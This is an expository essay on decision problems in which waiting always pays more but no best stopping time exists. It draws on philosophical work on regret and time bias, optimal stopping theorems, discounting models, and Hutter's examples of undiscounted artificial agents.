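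In its general form, Piaf's maxim seems to rule out stopping at any point. Arntzenius sets aside the problems that infinity creates for Desire Reflection, so we shouldn't assume he would apply the maxim here. In slides for a 2009 talk, the philosopher James Joyce distinguishes a strong rule about regret from a weak one. Under the strong rule, you cannot rationally choose an act if you know you will regret choosing it. Under the weak rule, such a choice is ruled out only if there is an alternative you would not regret.

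If we accept the strong rule and count any better alternative as grounds for regret, no policy for a waiting game is rational. This resembles casebash's view that perfect rationality is impossible in such games, and it doesn't help the agent choose. If we accept the weak rule, every policy is permissible, including never stopping. I find the weak rule more plausible, since it is hard to see how an agent can be at fault for regret it could not avoid, though it can still be at fault for how much regret it incurs.

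### Jack's dinner and Billy's cookies

In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan use foreseen regret to argue that people should treat all times alike. Most of us would rather have a pleasure ahead of us than behind us, a preference philosophers call *future bias*. Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects a bias towards the near future should give up future bias too. If they are right, rational agents must have a form of the indifference to time that the commenter stipulated.

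In *Future Bias and Regret*, Bnefsi sets out Greene and Sullivan's argument against future bias and replies to it. Greene and Sullivan count any preference for having done otherwise as regret. They assume that a fully informed agent is permitted to choose options it knows it will never regret over options it knows it will regret. In one of their examples, Jack wins a free dinner that he can take on any night of the coming week. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish the dinner were still to come. To avoid this regret he must put the dinner off until the last night, even though nothing about the dinner itself gives him a reason to wait. In another, Billy can have two cookies now or one later. If he eats the two, he will wish he had one to look forward to, so he chooses the one. Greene and Sullivan conclude that future bias is irrational because, together with a permissible wish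 to avoid regret, it leads to such plans.

Bnefsi replies that Jack's regret is temporary. Once the week is over, every possible dinner is in the past, and Jack no longer has a reason to prefer one night to another. In Bnefsi's view, only permanent regret is worth avoiding. That seems too strong if regret is painful, since a week of pain is bad even though it ends. But for an immortal agent that benefits from its payment every day, the distinction favours waiting, because an agent that stops later is behind one that stopped earlier only for a time, and then stays ahead for good.

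Billy's case is closer to a waiting game because it has no deadline. Bnefsi points out that no matter when Billy eats the single cookie, he will wish he had scheduled it for later. If he is determined to avoid regret, he will give up both offers. He could also put off eating the cookie forever, so that he always has it to look forward to and never wishes he had eaten it sooner.

Bnefsi concludes that when every option is regrettable, a rational agent chooses the least regrettable one, so Billy should eat the two cookies now. This is sensible advice for Billy, but an agent in the bounded game cannot follow it, because there is no least regrettable stop. The agent can still avoid the most regrettable policy, which is never to stop. The wider dispute about time remains open. In the 2024 survey *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both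 sides.

### A gamble better than anything it can pay

In the doubling version, the policy of stopping when a fair coin first lands heads introduces a different kind of regret. This policy amounts to the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. An agent that judges gambles by their average payment values this one above any sum the gamble can pay.

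Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* how this can lead an agent to a sure loss. Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket on a different coin and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with it, $50 poorer. The same thing would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she was certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home.

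Lin might foresee this and refuse to travel. Russell and Isaacs therefore change the story so that the stranger will come to her, tell her what her own ticket has paid, and offer to swap tickets if she adds $100. Lin knows that she will accept whatever she hears, because any actual result will disappoint her. She now considers that swap a bad deal, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have saved the $50 by meeting the stranger and keeping her ticket.

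The agent with the coin has the same difficulty. If heads comes up at step 4, it can collect 16 or begin a fresh series of tosses, which is worth more to it than 16. It has the same preference at whatever step heads comes up, so if it always acts on that preference, it never stops.

Russell and Isaacs attribute Lin's losses to her violating a principle that extends one of Savage's to infinitely many cases. If an agent will learn which of a list of possibilities is true, and would like B at least as much as A whichever it is, then it should like B at least as much as A now. Lin prefers the stranger's ticket given any result of her own, and her own given any result of the stranger's, but she cannot prefer each ticket to the other. In Arntzenius's terms, she can foresee that she will regret her choice once she learns the result.

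If they are right, a rational agent's values cannot allow an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. That excludes the doubling version and also the linear version, which contains the payments 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does not exclude the bounded version, because nothing in that version is twice as good as the first payment of 50, so an agent that obeys the principle can still face a waiting game with no best time to stop.

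Russell and Isaacs are not sure they are right. They discuss Methuselah, a character from the paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable to Russell and Isaacs, but the principle would normally forbid such preferences. Some philosophers also deny that a series of choices can be irrational if each choice is sensible when the agent makes it. Russell and Isaacs answer that this objection would undermine the usual argument for Savage's original principle just as much.

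Their case against Lin depends on her having had a better strategy, staying at home, that no other strategy was sure to beat. A waiting game has no such strategy. They write that when every strategy is worse than some other, choosing such a strategy "doesn't seem especially blameworthy". This is a good defence of an agent that stops at step 100, but taken literally it also excuses an agent that never stops, because every policy that beats never stopping is itself worse than some other policy.

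But the agent that stops could not have chosen an unbeaten policy, because none exists, while the agent that never stops could have avoided the worst policy by stopping at any step. A rule against choosing an option that is worse than every alternative is easy to obey in all three versions of the game, because it forbids only never stopping and leaves every stopping step open.

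## Theorems on when a best time to stop exists

A ban on the worst policy still leaves the agent free to stop at any step. Optimal stopping theory, a branch of probability, gives conditions under which a best policy exists. It grew out of statistics in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald studied how to decide, after each observation, whether to collect another. Chow, Robbins and Siegmund summarised its later development in their book *Great Expectations* (1971). Every version of the waiting game violates at least one of the theory's standard conditions.

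### The parts of a stopping problem

In the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, the statistician Thomas Ferguson describes an agent that watches a series of random events and may stop after any of them. The agent receives a reward Yₙ if it stops at step n, and Y∞ if it never stops. Yₙ can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Ferguson calls a policy for such a problem a *stopping rule*. The step at which the agent stops is the *stopping time*, which is infinite if the agent never stops. A stopping rule can use only what the agent already knows, so "stop just before the coin first lands tails" is not a stopping rule.

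The rewards for stopping don't determine Y∞, the reward for never stopping, so the problem has to specify it. In one of Ferguson's examples, the agent tosses a fair coin repeatedly and receives, on stopping, the proportion of tosses that landed heads. That proportion converges to one half, so Ferguson sets Y∞ at one half. In another, the agent is selling a house and pays a cost for each new offer. Waiting forever would cost an infinite amount, so Y∞ is minus infinity. In a waiting game, Y∞ is 0.

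### Two conditions that guarantee a best rule

The standard theorem says that a best stopping rule exists if two conditions hold:

1. *The finiteness condition.* The expected value of the largest reward along the way is finite: E[sup Yₙ] < ∞.
2. *The limit condition.* With probability 1, never stopping pays at least as much as the upper limit of the rewards along the way: lim sup Yₙ ≤ Y∞.

The largest reward is what an agent would collect if it could see the whole series before choosing where to stop. The upper limit is the highest level that the rewards keep coming close to, however long the agent has waited. If the rewards only ever rise, the upper limit is the level they approach. *Optimal Stopping under General Dependence Conditions* (Longnecker, 1983) takes the theorem from a 1967 paper by Siegmund. The theorem covers rules that sometimes or always wait forever, so the best rule may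 be one of those.

The bounded version of the waiting game meets the finiteness condition because no reward exceeds 100. It fails the limit condition because the rewards approach 100 while never stopping gives 0. The linear and doubling versions fail both conditions because their rewards grow without bound.

If never stopping yielded 100 in the bounded version, the limit condition would hold and never stopping would be the best policy. Ferguson gives a similar case in the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, where stopping at step n yields 1/(n+1) and never stopping yields 2. So the theorem does not assume that stopping is better than never stopping. The 2016 commenter's advice never to stop is bad in a waiting game only because of the payoff that the game assigns to never stopping.

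A best rule can also leave the agent waiting forever in some cases but not others. In the chapter *Applications. Markov Models*, Ferguson considers the owner of an option to buy a share at a fixed price, when the share price tends to fall and the option has no expiry date. The best rule is to use the option once the profit from doing so reaches the average, over all possible price paths, of the highest level it will ever reach. Suppose the profit starts at 0 and each day goes up by 1 with probability 1/3 or down by 1 with probability 2/3. That average is 1, so the owner should wait for a profit of 1. Half the time the profit never reaches 1 and the owner waits forever, which does no harm because the option is worthless by then.

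The house sale shows what the limit condition does. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and each costs c to obtain. Ferguson shows that if c is no more than one half, the seller should accept the first offer of at least 1 − √(2c). The seller should hold out for 0.8 if an offer costs 0.02, and for 0.98 if it costs 0.0002. If offers are free, the formula gives a threshold of 1, and an offer that high has no chance of arriving. Offers close to 1 keep coming, so the seller can still wait for 0.99 or 0.999, but a seller who never accepts one gets nothing. An agent in the bounded waiting game is in much the same position.

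The theorem can show that a best rule exists without identifying it. The game that pays the proportion of heads meets both conditions, since no reward exceeds 1 and the proportion approaches 1/2, which is the reward for never stopping. An agent whose first toss lands heads should stop, because 1 is the highest possible reward. After other results, the right choice is much less clear. In 1965, Chow and Robbins described a rule with an expected payment of more than 0.79.

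### A coin game with no best time to stop

A game can also violate only the finiteness condition. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin at each step. If all n flips so far have landed heads, the agent receives 2ⁿ × n/(n+1) for stopping. Once a tail has come up, it receives 0 whenever it stops. A step is live if no tail has come up yet.

Until a flip comes up tails, the agent does better on average by flipping again than by stopping. After two heads, stopping pays about 2.67, while one more flip leads to 6 or 0, an average of 3. In general, after n heads, flipping once more and then stopping is worth ½ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ × (n+1)/(n+2) on average, or 2ⁿ × (n+1)/(n+2). This is always more than the 2ⁿ × n/(n+1) the agent gets by stopping now.

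| Live step | Stopping now pays | One more flip is worth | Chance of getting this far | Value of the plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 1 in 8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 930.9 | 938.7 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.909 |

A plan to stop at step n pays off with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected payment at the start is n/(n+1). This rises towards 1 as n increases but never reaches it. With probability 1, an agent that never stops eventually flips a tail and gets 0. The expected payments at the start are therefore those of the bounded waiting game divided by 100.

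This game meets the limit condition. A tail is certain to come, after which the rewards stay at 0, and never stopping also pays 0. But the expected largest reward is infinite. A run of exactly K heads before the first tail has probability 1/2ᴷ⁺¹, and its largest reward is 2ᴷ × K/(K+1), so it adds K/(2(K+1)) to the expected largest reward. These contributions are 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for runs of one, two and three heads, and they approach 1/2 for longer runs, so their sum is infinite. An agent that could foresee the flips would have an infinite expected payment, but without foresight the expected payment is always below 1.

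casebash's Exploding Exponential Coin Game, which starts at 100 and triples with each head, breaks the same condition. It differs in that the expected payment grows without limit. If each head only doubled the stake, the larger prize would exactly offset the risk, and every plan with a fixed number of flips would be worth 100. All those plans would then be equally good and none could be improved on, yet the expected largest reward would still be infinite. A game can therefore have a best rule without meeting both conditions.

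A best time to stop can exist even when every step risks everything. One of Ferguson's examples is a burglar who keeps all he has stolen until he is caught, when he loses everything. If he gets away with each burglary nine times in ten, and the average haul is 1,000, he should retire once he has 9,000. At that point, one more burglary would leave him with an average of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000, the same as he already has. Above 9,000, his expected loss from another burglary exceeds his expected gain. The burglar's average haul stays the same as his fortune grows, whereas casebash's player can always triple the whole stake.

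| Game | Finiteness condition | Limit condition | Supremum of expected payments from fixed stopping plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | fails | fails | infinite |
| Bounded | holds | fails | 100 |
| Doubling | fails | fails | infinite |
| Coin game paying 2ⁿ × n/(n+1) | fails | holds | 1 |
| casebash's coin game | fails | holds | infinite |

Mathematicians sometimes manage without the finiteness condition. In *Existence of Optimal Stopping Rules for Rewards Related to S_n/n*, Siegmund, Simons and Feder found it easier to prove directly that best rules exist for the problems they studied. In 1970 Robbins extended the solution of the house sale to cases in which very high offers are common enough to violate the condition, but he compared only rules whose expected losses are finite. The difficulty, as Ferguson and Klass point out, is that this restriction seems to imply that any rule with a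 finite expected payment, however bad, is better than a rule whose possible gains and losses are so large that its expected payment is undefined.

### Looking one step ahead

The commenter's reasoning resembles what Ferguson calls the *one-stage look-ahead rule*. Under this rule, the agent stops as soon as stopping pays at least as much as it can expect from continuing for one step and then stopping. The rule often works well, and it gives the burglar the right time to retire. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, Ferguson notes that if a best rule exists, continuing is optimal whenever the look-ahead rule requires it.

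The commenter's argument depends on that "if". In the bounded waiting game and the coin game, an agent following the look-ahead rule continues at every live step, but no best rule exists. Ferguson discusses two similar examples and calls the look-ahead rule "the worst of all stopping rules" for them, because the agent continues forever and receives nothing. Looking further ahead would not help, since an agent in the bounded game that compares stopping now with the best it could do over the next 1,000 steps will also continue every time.

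In the textbook's worked answers, which begin with *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, Ferguson explains how the two conditions prevent this. Suppose the agent follows the look-ahead rule but has to stop by some deadline. Working backwards from the deadline shows that whenever the agent continues under the rule, following it is worth more on average than stopping at once. We then move the deadline later and later. Some of the agent's expected payment comes from cases in which it stops before the deadline, and the rest from cases in which it is still waiting when the deadline arrives. If both conditions hold, the payments in the second group do not lose value when we remove the deadline.

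In the bounded game, the agent is always waiting when the deadline arrives. It collects 99.9 if the deadline is at step 999 and 0 if there is no deadline. The limit condition rules out this kind of drop. In the coin game, a later deadline makes the agent less likely to be on a live step when it arrives, but the payment grows slightly faster than that chance shrinks. The expected payment stays close to 1 for any late deadline and falls to 0 without one. The finiteness condition rules out this second kind of drop.

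The look-ahead rule can also make an agent stop too soon. In a version of another of Ferguson's examples, the agent owes 0.9, and the debt grows to 1.9, 3.9, 7.9 and so on with each toss of a fair coin. At the step when the coin first lands heads, the agent can leave owing nothing. Tossing once and then leaving costs 0.95 on average, so under the look-ahead rule the agent pays the 0.9 now. But it should wait for heads, however long that takes, because heads is certain to come eventually and the agent then pays nothing.

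### Preserving value and collecting it

In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, the statistician behind minimax regret, found another way to test whether a policy is best. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated their result in more standard probability theory. According to the lecture notes *Thrifty and equalizing policies*, David Blackwell used it in 1970 for problems in which the agent wants the largest total reward. *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010) reports that the result holds "in great generality".

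The test uses the *attainable value* at each step, the supremum of the expected payments the agent could still get from then on. In the bounded game, this is 100 at every step until the agent stops. A policy is *thrifty* if none of its actions lowers, on average, the attainable value plus anything the agent has collected. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives an equivalent definition for its own problem, in which the attainable value under a thrifty policy is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A policy is *equalizing* if the expected attainable value shrinks towards zero over time. A policy is best if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing.

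We can see why by keeping accounts. At each step, the agent collects some of the attainable value, keeps some available for later, and may lose some through a poor choice. When the attainable value at the start is finite, adding up all the steps gives:

attainable value at the start − expected payment = expected value lost along the way + expected value never collected

The left side is the policy's shortfall, or its regret in the sense used in minimax regret. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if both terms are zero. A thrifty policy makes the first term zero, and an equalizing policy makes the second zero.

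An agent that stops at step 9 of the bounded game keeps the full 100 available while it waits, then collects 90 and loses 10, so its policy is equalizing but not thrifty. An agent that never stops loses nothing at any step but never collects any of the 100, so its policy is thrifty but not equalizing. The commenter was right that the agent loses nothing by any single decision to wait. But the agent has to stop to collect anything, and stopping at any step loses part of the 100, so no policy is both thrifty and equalizing.

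In the coin game, the attainable value is 2ⁿ at live step n and 0 after a tail. A flip turns 2ⁿ into 2ⁿ⁺¹ or 0 with equal probability, so the average stays the same and flipping is thrifty. The agent reaches live step n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value left to collect is 1 at every step. Flipping forever is not equalizing because this expected value never shrinks. In almost every series of flips, the agent soon gets a tail and has nothing left to collect, but the rare long runs of heads are valuable enough to keep the average at 1.

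Engelbert and Engelbert (1979) define a related quantity, the "value at time infinity", as the largest gain the agent can still obtain no matter how long it has already waited. In the bounded game this value is 100, while an agent that never stops gets 0.

Dynamic programming, a standard method for solving such problems, fails because of the same gap. We first compute the attainable value, then look for a policy that takes a value-preserving action at every step, called a *greedy* policy. Bellman's principle of optimality holds when the greedy policies are exactly the best ones. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) points out that the attainable value can exist even though no policy achieves it. This happens in the bounded game, where the only greedy policy is never to stop, so the method selects the worst policy available.

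### How close to the best an agent can get

A policy is *near-optimal* for a given tolerance if its expected payment is within that tolerance of the supremum. Dubins and Savage did not consider such policies, and Sudderth supplied the conditions for them. If the supremum is finite, the agent can meet any tolerance above zero. The supremum is the smallest upper limit on the expected payments, so some policy must have an expected payment greater than the supremum minus the tolerance. In the bounded game, an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 can stop at step 999 or later. In the coin game, planning to stop at step 9 gives an expected payment within 0.1 of the supremum.

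In the linear game, no fixed stopping step comes within any finite tolerance of the supremum, because the supremum is infinite. But random stopping can produce an infinite expected payment there, as it can in the doubling game. Suppose the agent stops at step 1 with probability 1/2, at step 2 with probability 1/3 if it gets that far, at step 3 with probability 1/4, and so on. It is certain to stop eventually, and its expected payment is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound. Following the same procedure and then waiting one extra step would always pay 1 more, but both policies have an infinite expected payment, so comparing expected payments doesn't show that the second is better.

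Even when the supremum is finite, a policy that is near-optimal at the start may not remain so. Before the first flip of the coin game, a plan to stop at step 9 is only 0.1 short of the supremum. An agent that reaches step 9 with all heads can stop for 460.8, but the attainable value is then 512, so stopping gives up 51.2. No policy based only on the present step can stay within 0.5 of the attainable value at every live step, because stopping at live step n gives up 2ⁿ/(n+1), which is at least 1, and making a stop very unlikely leaves too great a chance of never stopping.

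Blackwell found a limit of this kind for problems with non-negative rewards and no discounting. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) describes Blackwell's example of a problem with no near-optimal plan in the sense he had used for discounted problems. A percentage tolerance is easier to meet in the coin game. An agent that continues until step 9 and stops at any live step from then on can expect at least 90 per cent of the attainable value, whichever live step it starts from.

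Like Savage's minimax regret, these results don't determine what tolerance the agent should adopt. If an agent in the bounded game is about to stop at step 99, with a tolerance of 1, it could gain another 0.9 by waiting until step 999. If it is indifferent to duration, the payments give it no reason to turn down the 0.9. The same is true at step 999 and at every later step. Justifying a particular tolerance requires something beyond the payments, such as a cost of waiting or a principle that permits an agent to settle for a good enough result when it could have had a better one.

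## Models that put a price on time

An agent can have a reason to stop, even though the payment keeps growing, if delay makes a payment worth less to it. Economists usually model this by discounting each payment, which means multiplying it by a weight that shrinks with delay. An agent that doesn't care how long it waits gives every payment a weight of 1. Whether discounting creates a best time to stop depends on how fast the weights fall and how fast the payment grows.

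### When exponential discounting gives a best time to stop

Under *exponential discounting*, each further year of delay reduces a payment's weight by the same proportion. Computer scientists call this geometric discounting when time comes in steps. If the yearly rate is r and the payment after t years is f(t), stopping at t is worth f(t)e^(−rt) to the agent at the start. Waiting raises the payment at the proportional rate f′(t)/f(t) and lowers its weight at the rate r, so the agent should wait while the payment grows faster than r and stop when its growth rate has fallen to r.

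In the linear game, with one step a year, a payment of t grows at the rate 1/t. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the agent should stop when 1/t = 0.05, in year 20. In the bounded game, the growth rate is 1/(t(t+1)), which falls to 5 per cent in year 4, when the payment is 80.

| Stop in year | Linear game, discounted | Bounded game, discounted | Doubling game, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 47.6 | 1.9 |
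| 4 | 3.27 | 65.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 6.07 | 55.1 | 621 |
| 20 | 7.36 | 35.0 | about 386,000 |
| 40 | 5.41 | 13.2 | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.7 | about 8.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting at 5 per cent does not give the agent a best time to stop in the doubling game, because the payment grows at a constant rate of about 69.3 per cent a year (the natural logarithm of 2). An agent that discounts at a higher rate should take the payment at once. If it discounts at a lower rate, a later stop is always better, just as it is without discounting. If the two rates are equal, every date is equally good.

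The two conditions from optimal stopping theory explain the difference. In the linear and bounded games, discounted payments never exceed a fixed sum and eventually fall towards 0, the payoff from never stopping. Both conditions therefore hold, and a best policy exists. The doubling game still violates both when discounted at 5 per cent.

### A risk that the game will end

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance before each step of the linear game that the game closes and pays nothing. The agent still does not care how long the game lasts. If it waits once more at step n, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing n and a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1. The expected loss of 0.01n equals the expected gain of 0.99 at step 99, so stopping at step 99 or step 100 is best. At the start, either plan has an expected payment of about 36.6.

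The same figures would describe an agent that faced no risk but discounted by 1 per cent a step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) offers a philosophical justification for geometric discounting, which is that it suits an agent that has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens after its death. But an impatient agent, unlike one that only fears the game will close, would give up part of a guaranteed payment to have it sooner.

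The LessWrong post *An optimal stopping paradox* argues that neither risk nor discounting ends the delay. In its example, an owner must decide when to sell a company whose value grows steadily, reaching βt after t years. The company has a constant risk α of shutting down, so it survives to time t with probability e^(−αt). According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits at the start will wait forever and receive nothing. The post claims that exponential discounting makes no difference, because waiting adds expected reward and selling adds none.

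The owner of a growing company has more to lose by waiting to sell as the company's value rises. Suppose the company starts from nothing, gains $1 million in value a year and has a 10 per cent yearly risk of closing. In year 2 it is worth $2 million, so waiting another year brings an expected loss of $0.2 million in return for growth of $1 million. In year 10 the expected loss equals the growth, and in year 15 it is $1.5 million. The owner should sell in year 10, and will still want to when year 10 arrives.

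The post considers this plan, choosing the date T that maximises βTe^(−αT), but calls selling irrational if the company is still running at T. That would be true only if the owner kept the company's accumulated value after a shutdown and risked only future growth. Selling brings a reward because it secures a sum the owner could otherwise lose.

The post's reasoning would be correct for a company that grew by a constant percentage. If the company grew 15 per cent a year and had a 10 per cent risk of closing each year, the owner would face the same choice every year at a larger scale, and waiting would always be better on average. casebash's coin game works this way. In the post's own example, the value rises by a constant amount, so the growth becomes small compared with what the owner stands to lose.

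### Doubt about whether the risk exists

Stopping at step 99 or 100 is best only if the agent is certain that the linear game carries a risk of closing. Suppose the agent instead gives a 1 per cent chance to the game having no risk and a 99 per cent chance to the original risk of 1 per cent a step. A plan to stop at step n is then worth n × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99ⁿ).

| Stop at step | Certain of a 1% risk | 1% chance that there is no risk |
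|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| 102 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| 620 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 50 |
| 50,000 | almost 0 | 500 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The value of stopping at step n peaks at step 102, falls until about step 620, and then rises without limit, because the chance that the game is safe contributes 0.01n however late the agent stops. The agent therefore again has no best plan, and stopping at any step from 3,725 onwards is better than the best early stop. A smaller chance of a safe game only delays the point after which waiting beats any early stop. If the agent thinks that chance is one in a million, the point comes at about 37 million steps.

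An agent that follows one of these late plans also grows more confident that there is no risk as it waits. If it is still in the game at step 1,000, it should be more than 99 per cent sure, because a game with a 1 per cent risk would almost certainly have closed by then.

The bounded game is much less sensitive to such doubts. No payment exceeds 100, so a 1 per cent chance of a safe game adds at most 1 to the value of a very late stop, while stopping at step 10 is worth about 82. If the chance of a safe game is ε, very late stops are worth close to 100ε, and stopping earlier, at step n, is better whenever n × 0.99ⁿ is greater than ε/(1−ε). The left side has a maximum of about 36.6, so a best stopping point exists unless the agent is more than about 97 per cent sure that there is no risk. A risk of closure is therefore much less likely to remove the puzzle when payments are unlimited.

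### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of plan

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 study of such reversals. An exponential discounter would never switch, because each extra day of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the weight on a payment t years away is 1/(1+kt), which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

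An agent that discounts hyperbolically values stopping the linear game in year t at t/(1+kt), which keeps rising towards 1/k but never reaches it. If k is 0.05, the limit is 20, and the value is 10 in year 20, 16.7 in year 100 and 19.6 in year 1,000. The discounted game is therefore bounded, but at the start the agent still has no best year to stop.

Yet this agent will stop if it measures delay from the current year instead of from the start. In year s, it can take s now or wait d more years for s+d, which it currently values at (s+d)/(1+0.05d). Before year 20, a longer wait is always better. In year 20, it values every later payment at exactly 20, the same as stopping. After that, it prefers to take the payment immediately. For example, at the start it prefers 30 in year 30, which it values at 12, to 21 in year 21, which it values at about 10.2. But in year 21 it values the 30 at only about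 20.7, so it takes the 21 and stops.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of reversal in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter credit him with showing that if an agent's weights depend only on the length of the delay, its plans are guaranteed to stay consistent only if it discounts exponentially. They then let the weights depend on the agent's age or on the date, and find that plans stay consistent if and only if the relative weight of any two future dates never changes as the agent gets older. In their proof, the agent chooses between an earlier reward and a later one, with the amounts set so that it values both equally. If the relative weights later changed, it would come to prefer one of them.

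Inconsistent weights can also make an agent wait forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, stopping at step n pays n/(n+1), which is the bounded game with the payments divided by 100. Their agent cares only about what it receives at the present step and the next. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 next, so it waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it continues this way forever, always intending to stop at the next step. An exponential discounter in the same game stops after a finite wait. If it discounts by 1 per cent a step, it will take 9/10 at step 9 or 10/11 at step 10, which are equally good because 0.99 × 10/11 = 9/10.

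In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied people who put off a task each day while intending to do it the next. In the simplest model, the agent applies an extra discount to everything after today. Suppose that collecting the payment requires paperwork that means a loss of 10 on the day the agent does it, that each day of delay adds a loss of 2, and that the agent counts later losses at half. Doing the paperwork today means a loss of 10. Doing it tomorrow means a loss of 12, which the agent counts as 6, so it decides to wait until tomorrow. If it repeats the calculation each morning and ignores what it has already lost, it makes the same decision every time. After 30 days it has lost 60 through a delay it never planned. In a bounded waiting game, this reason to postpone would remain even after the payment had almost stopped growing.

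The same bias can make an agent stop early if stopping has no immediate cost. Suppose an agent in the bounded game values every later payment at 90 per cent of its amount, however late it arrives. At step 8 the agent could take 88.9, but it prefers to wait until some step after 80, when the payment is more than 98.8, which it values at more than 88.9. At step 9 it can take 90, and it values every later payment at less than 90 because none reaches 100. It therefore stops at step 9, although at step 8 it planned to wait at least 73 more steps.

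Economists call an agent *naive* if it expects to keep to its present plan and *sophisticated* if it knows how its preferences will change. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki trace this distinction to Strotz. A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players whose choices it must predict. Lattimore and Hutter apply this to their agent that looks only two steps ahead, and find two policies that no later self would want to abandon. One stops at any odd step and the other at any even step.

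Under the policy of stopping at even steps, the agent knows at step 2 that if it waits, it will also wait at step 3. A payment at step 4 is too far away to be worth waiting for, so it takes the 2/3. At step 1 it foresees this and waits for the 2/3 instead of taking 1/2. Under the policy of stopping at odd steps, it takes the 1/2 immediately. Because this agent foresees its own choices, it doesn't wait forever, but it gets at most 2/3 when it could have had almost 1.

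The problem is harder in games with continuous time, because the agent has a different self at every instant. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives conditions under which repeatedly revising a stopping policy leads to one that all these selves will follow.

### More patient agents usually stop later

A lower discount rate makes it best to stop later. In the linear game, the best year to stop is 1 divided by the rate, which is year 20 at 5 per cent, year 100 at 1 per cent and year 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. In the bounded game, the best time to stop is year 4 at 5 per cent, about halfway through year 10 at 1 per cent, and early in year 32 at 0.1 per cent.

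In *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, Quah and Strulovici (2010) prove that a more patient agent stops no earlier than a less patient one if the payment for stopping is never negative and stays within fixed limits. They call one agent more patient than another if the ratio of the weights it places on future payments to the other's weights never falls as the delay gets longer. The result also covers payments that depend on chance and income or costs before stopping.

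The pattern can reverse when stopping brings a loss. Quah and Strulovici consider a chore that the agent has to do by a deadline and that gets worse at a constant percentage rate. If it gets 5 per cent worse each year, an agent with a discount rate of 3 per cent does it at once, while one with a rate of 8 per cent waits until the deadline. The more patient agent stops first because it gives more weight to the future loss.

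They also find that a naive agent always stops later than a sophisticated one with the same weights. The two-step agent is an extreme case, since it never stops if naive and stops by step 2 if sophisticated. Sophistication can even make a patient agent stop before an impatient one. A patient agent that expects to become still more patient may stop immediately to keep its later selves from starting projects with very distant rewards. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013), the published version of this work, lists earlier stopping by a more patient agent among the counterintuitive results that such complications can produce.

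### Hutter's agent that puts off its reward

If a more patient agent does best to stop later, a perfectly patient one may never stop. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses an example of this to show why removing the discount from an artificial agent's goal can be disastrous. The agent receives nothing until it switches from one action to another, and if it switches in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. An agent that will live for m cycles does best to switch in cycle m. As m increases, the switch moves later without limit, and the policy for an endless life is never to switch, which earns the agent 0 when it could have had almost 1.

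Hutter summarises the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy", although in another of his examples the agent works too hard. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent earns a holiday of l days by first working for the square root of l days. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would give it only about 73 days off. But the longer the agent will live, the longer it should work before resting, and an agent that plans for an endless life works forever.

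Hutter regards this behaviour as exactly right for a finite life. Only the policy for an endless life fails, just as never stopping fails in the bounded game.

Judging the agent by its average reward over an endless life also gives it no reason to stop waiting today instead of tomorrow, because any finite wait at the start leaves that average unchanged.

Discounting would make these agents stop, but Hutter objects, "Every damping introduces a time scale." If an agent multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each cycle of delay, it effectively plans no more than 10 to 20 cycles ahead. Whatever factor its designer chooses, some task will require planning further ahead. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

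Hutter is more sympathetic to weights that depend on the agent's age. If the weight on cycle k is 1/(k(k+1)), the total weight on cycle k and everything after it is 1/k, and half of this falls within the next k cycles. The agent therefore looks about as far ahead as it has lived, which he thinks is roughly how people plan. Its plans are consistent because the relative weight of any two dates never changes.

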